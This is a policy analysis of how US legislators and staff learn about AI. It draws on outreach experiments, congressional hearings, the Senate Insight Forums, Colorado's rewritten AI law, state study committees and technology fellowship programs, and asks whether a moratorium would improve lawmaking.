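*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023) reports the only one of these experiments that was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet, others received a story, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the message stressed economic competition or ethics. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar in December.

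Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Legislators engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. This makes it hard to spread knowledge evenly, because legislators with the fewest resources probably need the help most and are the least likely to open the email.

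Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. Someone who clicked on a fact sheet showed interest, but may have read all of it or closed it after ten seconds. That person may also have been an aide who never mentioned it to the legislator. If few offices would have clicked anyway, a rise of 28 or 34 percent could amount to a small number of offices. Very few legislators answered the survey on AI that the same researchers helped to run that December.

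In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff write that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly". Their data can't support that, because they measured attention, not learning. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. A legislator who read it would learn that these systems make mistakes with serious consequences. To write the law, they would also need to know how often that happens and whether an accuracy standard would have protected Williams better than a rule on how police may use a match, and they would not learn either from the story.

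The finding is still useful. A moratorium would give legislators time to learn, but somebody would have to get them to spend it on AI, and a good story appears to work as well as a fact sheet for that.

### Whether officials accept evidence they dislike

All of this assumes that legislators will believe what they hear. Lee (2021) tested this in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* In a national survey, he showed state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Positions shifted among both Republicans and Democrats, whichever way the evidence pointed. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the work almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports a newer experiment in which strong evidence could again shift the attitudes of local officials across the United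 States.

Research in Denmark is less encouraging. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of different service providers and asked which did better. The politicians tended to misread the figures when the right answer went against their views on public and private provision. Giving them more evidence made this worse. Zelizer cites the study as a reason to doubt that politicians from opposing parties can learn much from each other, although his own caucus experiment had better results.

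These results may be compatible. Lee gave officials a conclusion that experts had already reached, while the Danish politicians had to interpret numbers on a question that divides left from right. If that is the explanation, AI briefings are likely to work less well on the biggest questions, such as how dangerous advanced systems will become and how soon. Experts disagree on these, so there is often no settled finding to pass on. Legislators would have to weigh competing claims themselves, and their politics could influence them most there. An expert can simply answer a narrower question, such as whether a draft definition covers a spellchecker.

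Better information might not bring the parties closer together either. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, asked government officials and members of the public the same factual questions. The officials were consistently better informed, but Republicans and Democrats among them were just as far apart on the facts as partisans in the public. The survey covers one point in time, so it can't show what a briefing would do. But these officials work on policy for a living and are still divided, so a few months of extra study seems unlikely to bring them closer together.

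### Boot camps and a master's degree

Courses offer more time than a briefing, but there is much less evidence on them. In 2022 Stanford University began holding a three-day AI boot camp for a few dozen congressional staff at a time. At 30 staff a year, it would take almost 18 years to train one person from each of the 535 offices in the House and Senate, and many of the early graduates would have left Congress long before then. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington that Congress chartered, used to run a six-week series of AI seminars for staff. The Trump administration put nearly all the center's employees on leave in 2025.

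Nobody seems to have published a rigorous evaluation of either program, though it wouldn't be difficult to do. If a course has more applicants than places, the organizers could admit people by lottery and later ask both those admitted and those turned away to criticize the same draft bill. Comparing graduates with staff who never applied would be misleading, because people who spend three days in August on an AI course were probably already reading about AI.

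A three-day general course differs in kind from the short briefings that researchers have tested, so its length doesn't guarantee that it will do more. Zelizer explained particular bills that legislators could act on within weeks, and the Pennsylvania State team started from what each office was already working on. A boot camp covers how the technology works, often before there is any bill to apply it to. That could prepare staff better for unexpected issues, or they could forget most of it by the time a bill arrives. Nobody has followed up a year or two later to find out, for the courses or for the briefings.

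Representative Don Beyer's return to school shows how long a deeper education takes. He started at George Mason University in 2022 and had to take undergraduate courses before he could begin graduate work in machine learning. He has taken roughly one class at a time around his work in the House. George Mason's master's degree in computer science requires ten courses. At one course a semester, those would take five years, or two and a half times as long as a two-year moratorium, and the preparatory courses would add to that.

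It is hard to tell what Beyer's studies have changed, because he was interested in AI before he enrolled. In December 2023 he and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers of large AI models disclose more about their training data and how the models work. It died when that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the 2026 draft on state AI laws, also has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, from the University of California, Los Angeles. If Fong is right about how members influence one another, both men could help colleagues who will never take a course. But Obernolte earned his degree long before he entered politics, and Beyer began studying four years before the data-center bill.

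## What hearings, expert forums and study task forces produce

Hearings are the best-known way for a legislature to gather information, and a moratorium on AI would probably bring more of them. The House requires only a week's public notice, so a committee could hold dozens during a two-year halt. How much members would learn depends on who testifies and whether members have already decided what they want to hear.

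### How a hearing works

Much of the learning takes place before the hearing, and staff do most of it. According to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a set of Congressional Research Service guides to committee practice, staff write the chair a memo on the hearing's scope, possible witnesses and political "message". They choose and often interview witnesses, and they prepare briefing books that compare the relevant bills, collect laws and court decisions, and suggest questions. The guides also note that committees often ask for written testimony to arrive only 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, so an aide may have a single evening to work out which claims to challenge. An aide who prepared for ten AI hearings could learn a great deal.

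Members probably don't learn much from hearings. A committee usually needs only two members present to take testimony. Each member can question each witness for five minutes, including the answers. A member who wants to know whether any test could detect a dangerous model before its release has to ask, listen and follow up in that time, and the next member may then change the subject. Twenty members could question a panel for 100 minutes without anyone getting past a second question.

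House rules offer ways around this. A committee can let selected members or its professional staff question a witness for up to an hour, split equally between the parties. It can also hold a seminar or roundtable. These formats suit a technical subject much better, and committees can use them without a moratorium.

The chair has the final say on who testifies. Since 1971, House rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Members rarely invoke the rule because the majority normally agrees to invite someone the minority wants, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). This gives each party a voice, but neither has to choose the most knowledgeable witness. Some committees look for every reasonable point of view, while others, according to CRS, invite only witnesses who hold a particular one.

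A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May 2025. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* previewed the testimony. Witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce and R Street, a free-market think tank, were expected to warn that state laws could throttle AI, and a witness for the Democrats was expected to defend those laws as the only protection while Congress failed to act. The R Street witness, Adam Thierer, had co-written a paper supporting the moratorium on state laws. The House passed the package containing that moratorium the next day, so any member whose mind the hearing changed had about a day to act.

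### Who testifies, and when

*How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You) covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses. Corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups together supplied 17 percent, twice the share of think tanks and universities and about seven times that of labor unions. Business witnesses were more prominent before some committees, including Energy and Commerce. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its 1970s peak, though records for the last few years are incomplete.

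To compare what witnesses contribute, Ban and colleagues searched House transcripts from ten Congresses, starting in 1997, for words that tend to accompany analysis. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. But the gap between officials and citizens was only 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. Counting words also can't separate sound analysis from bad analysis in the same vocabulary, a weakness shared by the experiments that counted research phrases in legislators' posts. The ranking is believable, but it is weak evidence of how much more a committee learns from an official than from a citizen.

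Ban, Park and You (2025) found in *How Congress Gathers Information* that committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and corporations to hearings held without a bill. When committees have a bill to consider, they invite more people overall and relatively more from unions, trade associations and membership groups. The researchers think that committees explore an issue before taking a position, then look for support and try to find out who will object. They say that members with no firm position to defend are more open to different viewpoints.

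If they are right, the design of a moratorium affects what lawmakers learn from it. Bernie Sanders's data-center bill names in advance the laws that Congress would have to pass, so committees would soon be holding hearings on specific bills, with the kinds of witnesses those hearings attract. A moratorium that didn't name the laws would give committees more reason to explore, but it would also give AI companies more chance to shape members' views, since corporations testify relatively more often at that early stage.

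Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by about 2 points. The drop in officials came on issues the president had made a priority. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will face President Trump, who has made AI a priority. Committees may therefore hear somewhat less from federal employees who work on AI and more from researchers, though past shifts were small.

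Ban and colleagues also found that after Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. The office's staff had helped committees find scientists and judge between them, and without that help the committees may not have known whom to call. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on only two committees and Congress cut committee staff in the same year. Still, the finding suggests that a committee with little expertise of its own will also be worse at finding expertise elsewhere, and that giving it more time would not fix this.

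### What senators took from the first AI hearings

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. They produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, or about two working days. Leach (2026) analyzed the recordings and transcripts in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Eight of the 21 witnesses testified as employees of technology companies, and several academics had industry ties. Leach, who is openly critical of the industry, describes the participants as overwhelmingly its representatives, but the paper's witness list supports a weaker claim. Company employees still made up 38 percent of the witnesses, more than four times the share of corporate witnesses in the data that Ban and colleagues collected.

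Leach's best evidence is about caveats getting lost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senators can apparently leave a hearing with a less accurate picture than the witness gave them.

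Other examples are less convincing. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one from Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, as evidence that senators had absorbed the industry's way of talking. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker could not have been echoing the executive's testimony.

Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen," at a hearing where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. Both had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal compared the race to build AI to a gold rush. His objection was political, so more testimony about how the technology works would not have answered it.

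Congress's ideas about AI changed during that first year. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, reported on 28 hearings in *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023). Members started the year playing fake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency, and ended it talking about separate rules for each sector according to risk. Perhaps they had learned that a single agency would struggle to cover everything from medical devices to hiring. But an IBM executive had urged a similar approach at the first Judiciary hearing, asking senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Transcripts can't show whether members came to understand the issue better or heard one side's answer more often.

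### The Insight Forums and the House task force

Congress has already made two serious attempts to study AI without a moratorium. The first was a series of nine AI Insight Forums in the fall of 2023, hosted by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties. The opening forum lasted all day and was open to every senator, according to Hamilton County Reporter's *Sen. Young & colleagues hold first AI Insight Forum with tech leaders*. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended, along with leaders from research, education and civil society. Later forums covered jobs, elections, copyright, privacy, "doomsday scenarios" and national security, Fortune (2023) reported. At the last one, on 6 December, Schumer said that the hosts had "learned a great deal about AI, both its potential and its risks".

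The senators who hosted the forums published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, about eight months after the first forum. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that more than 150 experts took part. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few explicit limits on AI in the document. The senators mostly asked committees to look further into how existing laws apply. They also wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. That figure, the most specific number in the roadmap, came from a national security commission that had finished its work in 2021, and it was more than two years older than the forums.

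The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drew mostly negative reactions, according to Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024), although the head of IBM was among those who praised it. In the roadmap, the forums' hosts say they wanted to identify "emerging areas of consensus", so some of the disappointment was predictable. A senator could have come to understand a disputed issue much better without the roadmap showing it.

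The House made the second attempt in February 2024, when its leaders set up a Bipartisan Task Force on AI with twelve members from each party. Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the draft on state AI laws, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and in December 2024 published a report of over 250 pages with 89 recommendations, which was much more detailed than the Senate's roadmap. The whole exercise took ten months, so a legislature could fit a similar one into a one-year moratorium.

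The report's section on whether federal law should override state AI laws described the legal and policy issues as complex and recommended a study of the AI rules that already applied in different sectors. Five months later the House voted to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Members had this careful account from their own colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have delayed the vote.

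Very little became law, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no broad law on AI. The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. The House passed it 409 to 2. Members did not need months of expert advice to see why it was a good idea, so the forums and the task force probably deserve little of the credit. The most substantial bill to come from a member of either group is Obernolte's June 2026 draft, released 18 months after the task force reported. A two-year moratorium that began the day the House created the task force would have ended four months before the draft appeared.

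A supporter of a moratorium could argue that an expiry date would have forced Congress to act on what it had learned. It might have, but that argument supports a deadline, while the learning argument is that lawmakers need time. The senators needed about eight months for their study and the House members ten. Neither study resolved the disagreements over which rules to adopt and whether Washington or the states should make them, so lawmakers still had to settle those questions afterward.

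### Colorado's two-year delay

Colorado is the best example of a legislature that gave itself more time. It delayed the state's own AI law while companies went on building and using AI, so its experience is most relevant to the state-law moratorium.

In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. He had reservations and asked legislators to revisit the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. An official task force reported in early 2025. It sorted the disputed issues by how close the parties were to agreement, from small changes that most people accepted to firm disagreements. Legislators then failed to agree on amendments in their 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special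 session later that year, they could agree only to delay the law until June 2026.

A new working group that included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and the attorney general ended the deadlock. Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the deadline. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, and the new law starts on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

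The differences between the two laws give some idea of what legislators learned. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the original covered AI tools that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, and the replacement covers those that "materially influence" one. Companies no longer have to run risk-management programs or assess the impact of their systems, and courts will assign responsibility by fault instead of holding companies jointly liable. Consumers get notices, explanations of decisions and other rights, a system that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likens to the 1970 federal law on credit reports. Goodwin adds that the new law covers financial and health care companies more fully, so legislators did not weaken the law in every respect.

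The liability rules look like real learning, since they reflect a better understanding of how a company that builds an AI tool relates to a company that uses it. The change in the definition is harder to judge. "Materially influence" isn't obviously clearer than "substantial factor", and after two years of work legislators left part of the hardest question to the attorney general, who must now write rules that were optional under the old law. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court stay was holding up the attorney general.

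Legislators also missed the best evidence they could have had, because the original law never took effect and no company had to carry out one of its impact assessments. They dropped that duty without seeing whether the assessments would have caught discrimination or how much they would have cost. A year of enforcement, perhaps limited to large companies, would probably have taught them more than two years of postponement. The counterargument is that a badly drafted law does damage while everyone learns from it, and technology companies had warned that they might stop doing business in the state.

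Bargaining probably took up more of the two years than research did. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the replacement law to years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about costs. Legislators also faced outside pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions a federal legal challenge to the original act, and the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, but the privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had removed many important safety and testing requirements.

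Legislators had the task force's findings in early 2025 and used the special session to give themselves about five more months. They reached agreement only when the next deadline was weeks away. This resembles the state legislature where members consulted their officemates only about bills coming to a vote. Deadlines seem to make legislators act, but a deadline they can move is weak, and any legislature that enacts a moratorium can also extend it.

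### What state study committees learned and left out

Many states chose to study AI before regulating it. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had created AI committees, and they analyzed the 18 reports the committees had published. Some were legislative committees and others answered to governors. Most worked fast enough for a short moratorium. Where the researchers give both dates, every report except Vermont's came out in the calendar year the committee was created or the next one.

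The reports covered AI's benefits more fully than its risks. The researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in a given sector, and up to two for the risks. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks scored 21. For health care, the scores were 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risks of AI in agriculture.

The committees also concentrated on certain kinds of risk. Half of the reports covered AI systems that work worse for some groups of people, and half covered systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Only about three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, which appeared in 57 percent of the research papers that the study used for comparison. None mentioned that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with those of humans, a subject in 48 percent of the papers. These two kinds of risk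 most worry the people who want a pause in AI development, so legislators in those 18 states would have learned almost nothing from their committee's report about the main argument for one.

Migineishvili and colleagues recognize that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because they chose papers whose purpose was to list risks. A state committee also has good reasons to focus on benefits offices and hiring software, which its legislature can regulate more easily than the training of AI models. Still, a legislature that wants to learn about catastrophic risks has to tell its study group to look at them.

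The committees' choice of advisers may also have shaped the reports. New Jersey's task force drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Its report urged the state to put underserved communities first, though few of the participants could speak for them. The task force also rejected waiting until generative AI was better understood, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay." It was discussing whether state agencies should start using AI, and it reasoned that people learn about a technology by using it. That reasoning contradicts the case for a pause in AI development, but it fits well with the Pelican Institute's defense of the moratorium on state AI laws.

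Many of the recommendations were vague. Some committees never defined AI, and several called mainly for more data, more deliberation or another committee. Connecticut's working group wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Georgia's urged legislators to keep monitoring and updating state law without specifying which laws. Colorado's task force did identify a specific drafting problem, the unclear meaning of "consequential decisions". Oregon gave its task force perhaps the most sensible job, examining AI terms and definitions that legislators might use in bills. A narrow assignment like that would have produced something drafters could use, and it could easily fit into six months.

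Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but it is at least as likely that the legislatures that set them up were already interested in regulating AI.

### Whether study brings the parties together

If disagreement is the main obstacle, study would have to reduce it for a moratorium to help. Jacobson and colleagues' work on state legislatures from 2019 to 2022 provides mixed evidence on whether it would. In their survey, 73 percent of legislators considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with Democrats and Republicans only six points apart. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. This disagreement over the role of government is familiar and has little to do with AI.

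Illinois shows how agreement can fade as proposals become more specific. In 2019 its legislature required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. The bill cleared its House committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would make some employers report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they rejected and hired. It set no penalties based on the reported data, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Legislators presumably knew more about AI in hiring by then than in 2019.

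Jacobson and colleagues say this kind of early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it is cheap and implies that using AI is acceptable, while Democrats may see it as a first step toward stricter rules. Study and debate could then reveal that the parties had disagreed all along. That would improve understanding but make a law harder to pass.

Two Colorado bills offer some evidence that experts can help. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Industry groups disagreed with consumer and civil rights groups, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified on a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, which included a pause on new purchases. All six supported it. Some Republicans voted for it, including some who had opposed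 the insurance bill. In the survey, both parties also ranked academics as the second most important group to listen to on AI's social and ethical implications.

The academics may not have been the reason, however. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one from a trade group and one from Clearview AI. The police were divided, and a representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause on purchases. The insurers, by contrast, sent ten associations and knew how to lobby. Experts may have helped with the facial recognition bill mainly because no strong, united industry was arguing against them. AI developers have since become much better organized, so legislators who began a long study now would probably face more opposition than Colorado's did in 2022.

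Jacobson and colleagues think the chance for bipartisan cooperation has been shrinking since 2022. They studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often partisanship killed a bill. AI has not become a simple party issue, since 99 senators voted to strike the state-law moratorium in 2025 and a Republican and a Democrat wrote the 2026 draft together. But a two-year moratorium that began in early 2027 would run through the 2028 presidential campaign, when members of both parties will have strong reasons to emphasize their differences on AI.

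## What fellowships and expert staff add

Unlike hearings and boot camps, expert staff can answer a question on the day an office needs the answer. Congress gets some of its scientists and engineers through fellowships, in which an outside organization recruits and pays them and lends them to an office, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) founded its program in 1973. TechCongress, a nonprofit that former House aide Travis Moore started in 2015, places technologists in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

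Moore told Roll Call that technical expertise "needs to live in-house". Fellowships bring in expertise, but most fellows leave Congress when their placements end, and each new class takes many months to arrive.

### From application to useful work

The AAAS fellowship cycle takes a year. Applications for the 2026–27 class opened on 1 September 2025, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS's *2025-2026 Fellowship Cycle Calendar* (2025) lists finalists' interviews in late April, first offers in May and the start of the fellowship on 1 September 2026. Fellows then get about a week and a half of orientation.

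TechCongress takes a little over half as long. Applications for the class starting in January 2027 were due by 25 June 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Interviews and reference checks take eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. The fellows then spend three weeks learning how Congress works, including how to write a memo and plan a hearing, and about three more weeks interviewing with offices. These interviews can take longer, and in 2026 they ran through February and March. Early-career fellows finish in October and senior ones in December. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had a deadline of 30 August 2026 for jobs starting in 2027. It funds its fellows for one to two years, which would suit a two-year moratorium better.

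The best account of fellows' work is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr 2018), an evaluation that the consultant David Shorr carried out for TechCongress. He interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors, and found that fellows could take on significant work within two months. One noticed in the first month that a federal agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another took over a departing colleague's job after two months, until the office found a replacement. But a fellow who soon ran his own meetings admitted that at first his colleagues had probably spent more time fixing his work than they would have spent doing it themselves. When Shorr asked about longer placements, people described fellows hitting their stride after a year, which is about when they have to leave.

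If Congress enacted a moratorium in July 2027, just after a June application deadline, the next TechCongress class would start in January 2029. Its fellows would reach their offices by March and be doing substantial work by about May, 22 months into the moratorium. If Congress enacted it in May 2027, just before the deadline, the wait for substantial work would be about a year. Programs can add a round in an emergency, as TechCongress did during the pandemic with a one-time fellowship on Congress's own digital problems. But a legislature that wants expert help during a short moratorium should mostly count on the people it already has.

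### How many fellows work on AI

AAAS chose 148 fellows for 2025–26, including 38 who went to Congress, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of the 38 belonged to a special AI cohort. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows for the previous year. AAAS may have counted renewed fellowships differently in the two figures, but the program seems to have shrunk considerably while interest in AI was growing.

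TechCongress had hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026 and placed 15. Judging by the descriptions in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, nine of them work on AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was training and placing 35 fellows in 2026, its largest class so far, but it divides them among Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Even if all 35 worked on AI in Congress, the total from the three programs would be 50, or fewer than one for every ten members. The real number is probably much lower, although some AAAS fellows outside the AI cohort may also cover the subject.

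A few fellows in the right offices could still make a difference. Three of TechCongress's nine AI fellows went to House committees, where their advice can reach more than one member. Another joined Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office to work on issues including data centers and AI regulation. She and Bernie Sanders announced their data-center moratorium just as the fellows were starting, so this fellow would have had little time to shape it but more time to help with the House version.

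States have smaller programs. Colorado's first science fellows began in 2025 and spend a year with the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, according to the Denver Museum of Nature & Science's *Meet the Fellows*. Any legislator can ask for their help, whereas a fellow in a member's office works for that member. New York appointed six doctoral-level scientists to two-year positions across the state government in September 2026, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) reports. California placed University of California doctoral students in legislators' offices but later cut the program back.

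That cut came up in interviews with 24 California legislators, staff members and health policy experts. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert, 2023) quotes one who said almost nobody on the committee staff had a scientific background. The interviewee valued the fellows mainly because they knew how to find and read research papers. That skill would help with AI too, and it stays useful longer than knowledge of any particular model.

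### What fellows do and how well it works

Only two of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed had worked on bills. Seven had written letters for members to send to companies or agencies, six had helped prepare hearings, and five had joined meetings with visitors to the office. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their placement, and it judges success more by what the fellow learns. Khan, who works for the program, compares it to "a master's in Congress". That is a sensible aim for a career program, but it means the fellow may learn more than the office does.

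Fellows seem to be most useful when a company's representatives come to make their case. Shorr calls them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors", and both fellows and supervisors told him how much this helped. This technical understanding is narrow, but it is the kind Rush Holt thought Congress lacked. An office with such a fellow doesn't have to take an AI company's word for how a test or a safeguard works.

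An office may also not notice the limits of a fellow's technical expertise. One fellow disagreed with two other fellows on an issue in his own specialty, and became more careful about advising outside it. Someone who has trained language models may know little about the water supply of data centers or how courts assign liability, but a busy legislator could easily treat them as an expert on those subjects too. One fellow with a lot of policy experience thought that being an activist had helped more than being an engineer.

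Shorr's evaluation is the closest thing to an independent one, but it is not very independent. He wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance, and he put some of his suggestions for improvement in a separate, confidential report. Everyone he interviewed had taken part in the program. Seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow were based on the member's committee assignments, so these offices already had a reason to care about technology. The study also dates from 2018, when a class had about six people. Nobody seems to have compared offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't, so it is hard to say how much fellows improve the laws Congress writes.

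### How quickly the knowledge leaves

TechCongress reports in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) that 35 of its 130 fellows had taken full-time jobs on congressional staff after their placements by the end of 2025. Five of them came from the 2025 class of 14, and one of those five now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming on AI and data-center permitting.

TechCongress' broader claims are harder to interpret. It tells applicants that about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry, but its *About Us* page says that over two-thirds stay in the "public sector". These figures agree only if think tanks count as the public sector. Horizon says that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service, an equally broad category, and AAAS says only that many remain in policy work. All these figures come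 from the programs themselves, and none shows how long former fellows keep jobs in Congress.

If 27 percent of a class of 15 take staff jobs, as 35 of 130 did, four will remain in Congress after the placement ends. Assuming a quarter of those four then leave each year, about two (2.25) would still be working there two years later. The figure would be 2.6 if a fifth left each year and 1.8 if a third did.

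If the program kept recruiting 15 people a year, the number of former fellows on staff would level off at 16, with four joining and four leaving each year. Either doubling each class or halving the rate at which people leave would raise that to 32, but keeping people longer doesn't require a new round of orientation. Siegel Family Endowment (2023), a foundation, similarly thought that fellowships were a good way to introduce expertise but inefficient over the long term, and that helping fellows into staff jobs would work better.

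The same arithmetic applies to any aide who learns about AI during a moratorium. If a quarter of staff leave each year, about 17 of 30 aides who attended a boot camp in the first month would still be in their jobs two years later. An aide who moves to another congressional office takes the knowledge along, so Congress loses less than any one office does.

### Staff jobs, pay and turnover

Few congressional offices have room for a specialist. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who must cover every subject and run the district offices. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, describe decades of pressure on Congress to move staff from policy work to communications and constituent services. They propose adding senior science and technology jobs in members' offices, committees and support agencies. Committees are the natural place for such jobs, though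 their staffs have shrunk since 1980.

Pay makes it harder to keep technologists. The House has required offices to pay full-time staff at least $45,000 a year since 2022, though this minimum mostly matters to junior aides. The Federation of American Scientists offered a congressional fellow a stipend of $154,000 in 2026, according to its *Congressional Fellow*, so moving from a fellowship like that to a staff job could well mean earning less. A former TechCongress fellow told Shorr that returning to public service would mean a significant pay cut. Offices are also short of resources. One fellow who had come from Microsoft told TechCongress that congressional offices had no plans for easing in new staff: "You just get thrown in."

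Members leave too. In recent elections, roughly one House seat in six has gone to a new member, and when a member leaves, the staff of that office lose their jobs. More staff lose their jobs when party control changes, because the majority usually gets about two-thirds of the money for committee staff. Many Republican committee aides will therefore have to look for other work in January 2027, including some who will have spent two years learning about AI.

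Term limits make some of this turnover compulsory. California legislators can serve 12 years in total, so even if all of them stayed that long, an average of one in six would have to leave every two years. Ashtari and colleagues' interviewees said that term limits and low salaries also drove away staff, who took with them their knowledge of where to find impartial research. One said that people who didn't expect to make a career there were less likely to learn where information came from and would just check whether it supported their position.

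The interviews are reasonable evidence that people inside the California legislature see turnover as a problem. They can't show how much of the turnover comes from term limits and how much from pay, since California has both, and they didn't measure the turnover rate. Comparing similar states with and without term limits would be a better test. Better-staffed legislatures responded more to Schiff and Schiff's AI emails, but that may be because wealthier or more urban states had both larger staffs and more interest in AI.

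### Who pays the fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's summary of the report, critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress toward the long-term dangers of AI and away from more immediate rules that could restrict AI companies. Critics also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

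Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon, which ran the fellowships, replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Stretton's description was somewhat unfair, because a foundation with ties to AI companies is not itself an AI company, and the fellows were not employees of those companies.

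But Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer the objection either. A funder can influence Congress without giving anyone instructions, by choosing which subjects to pay for. People who apply for a fellowship on the risks of AI probably worry about those risks more than most engineers do. An office that takes such a fellow will hear more about catastrophic risks. That may be good, since the 18 state committee reports on AI barely mentioned those risks, but it means a foundation helps decide what Congress hears more about.

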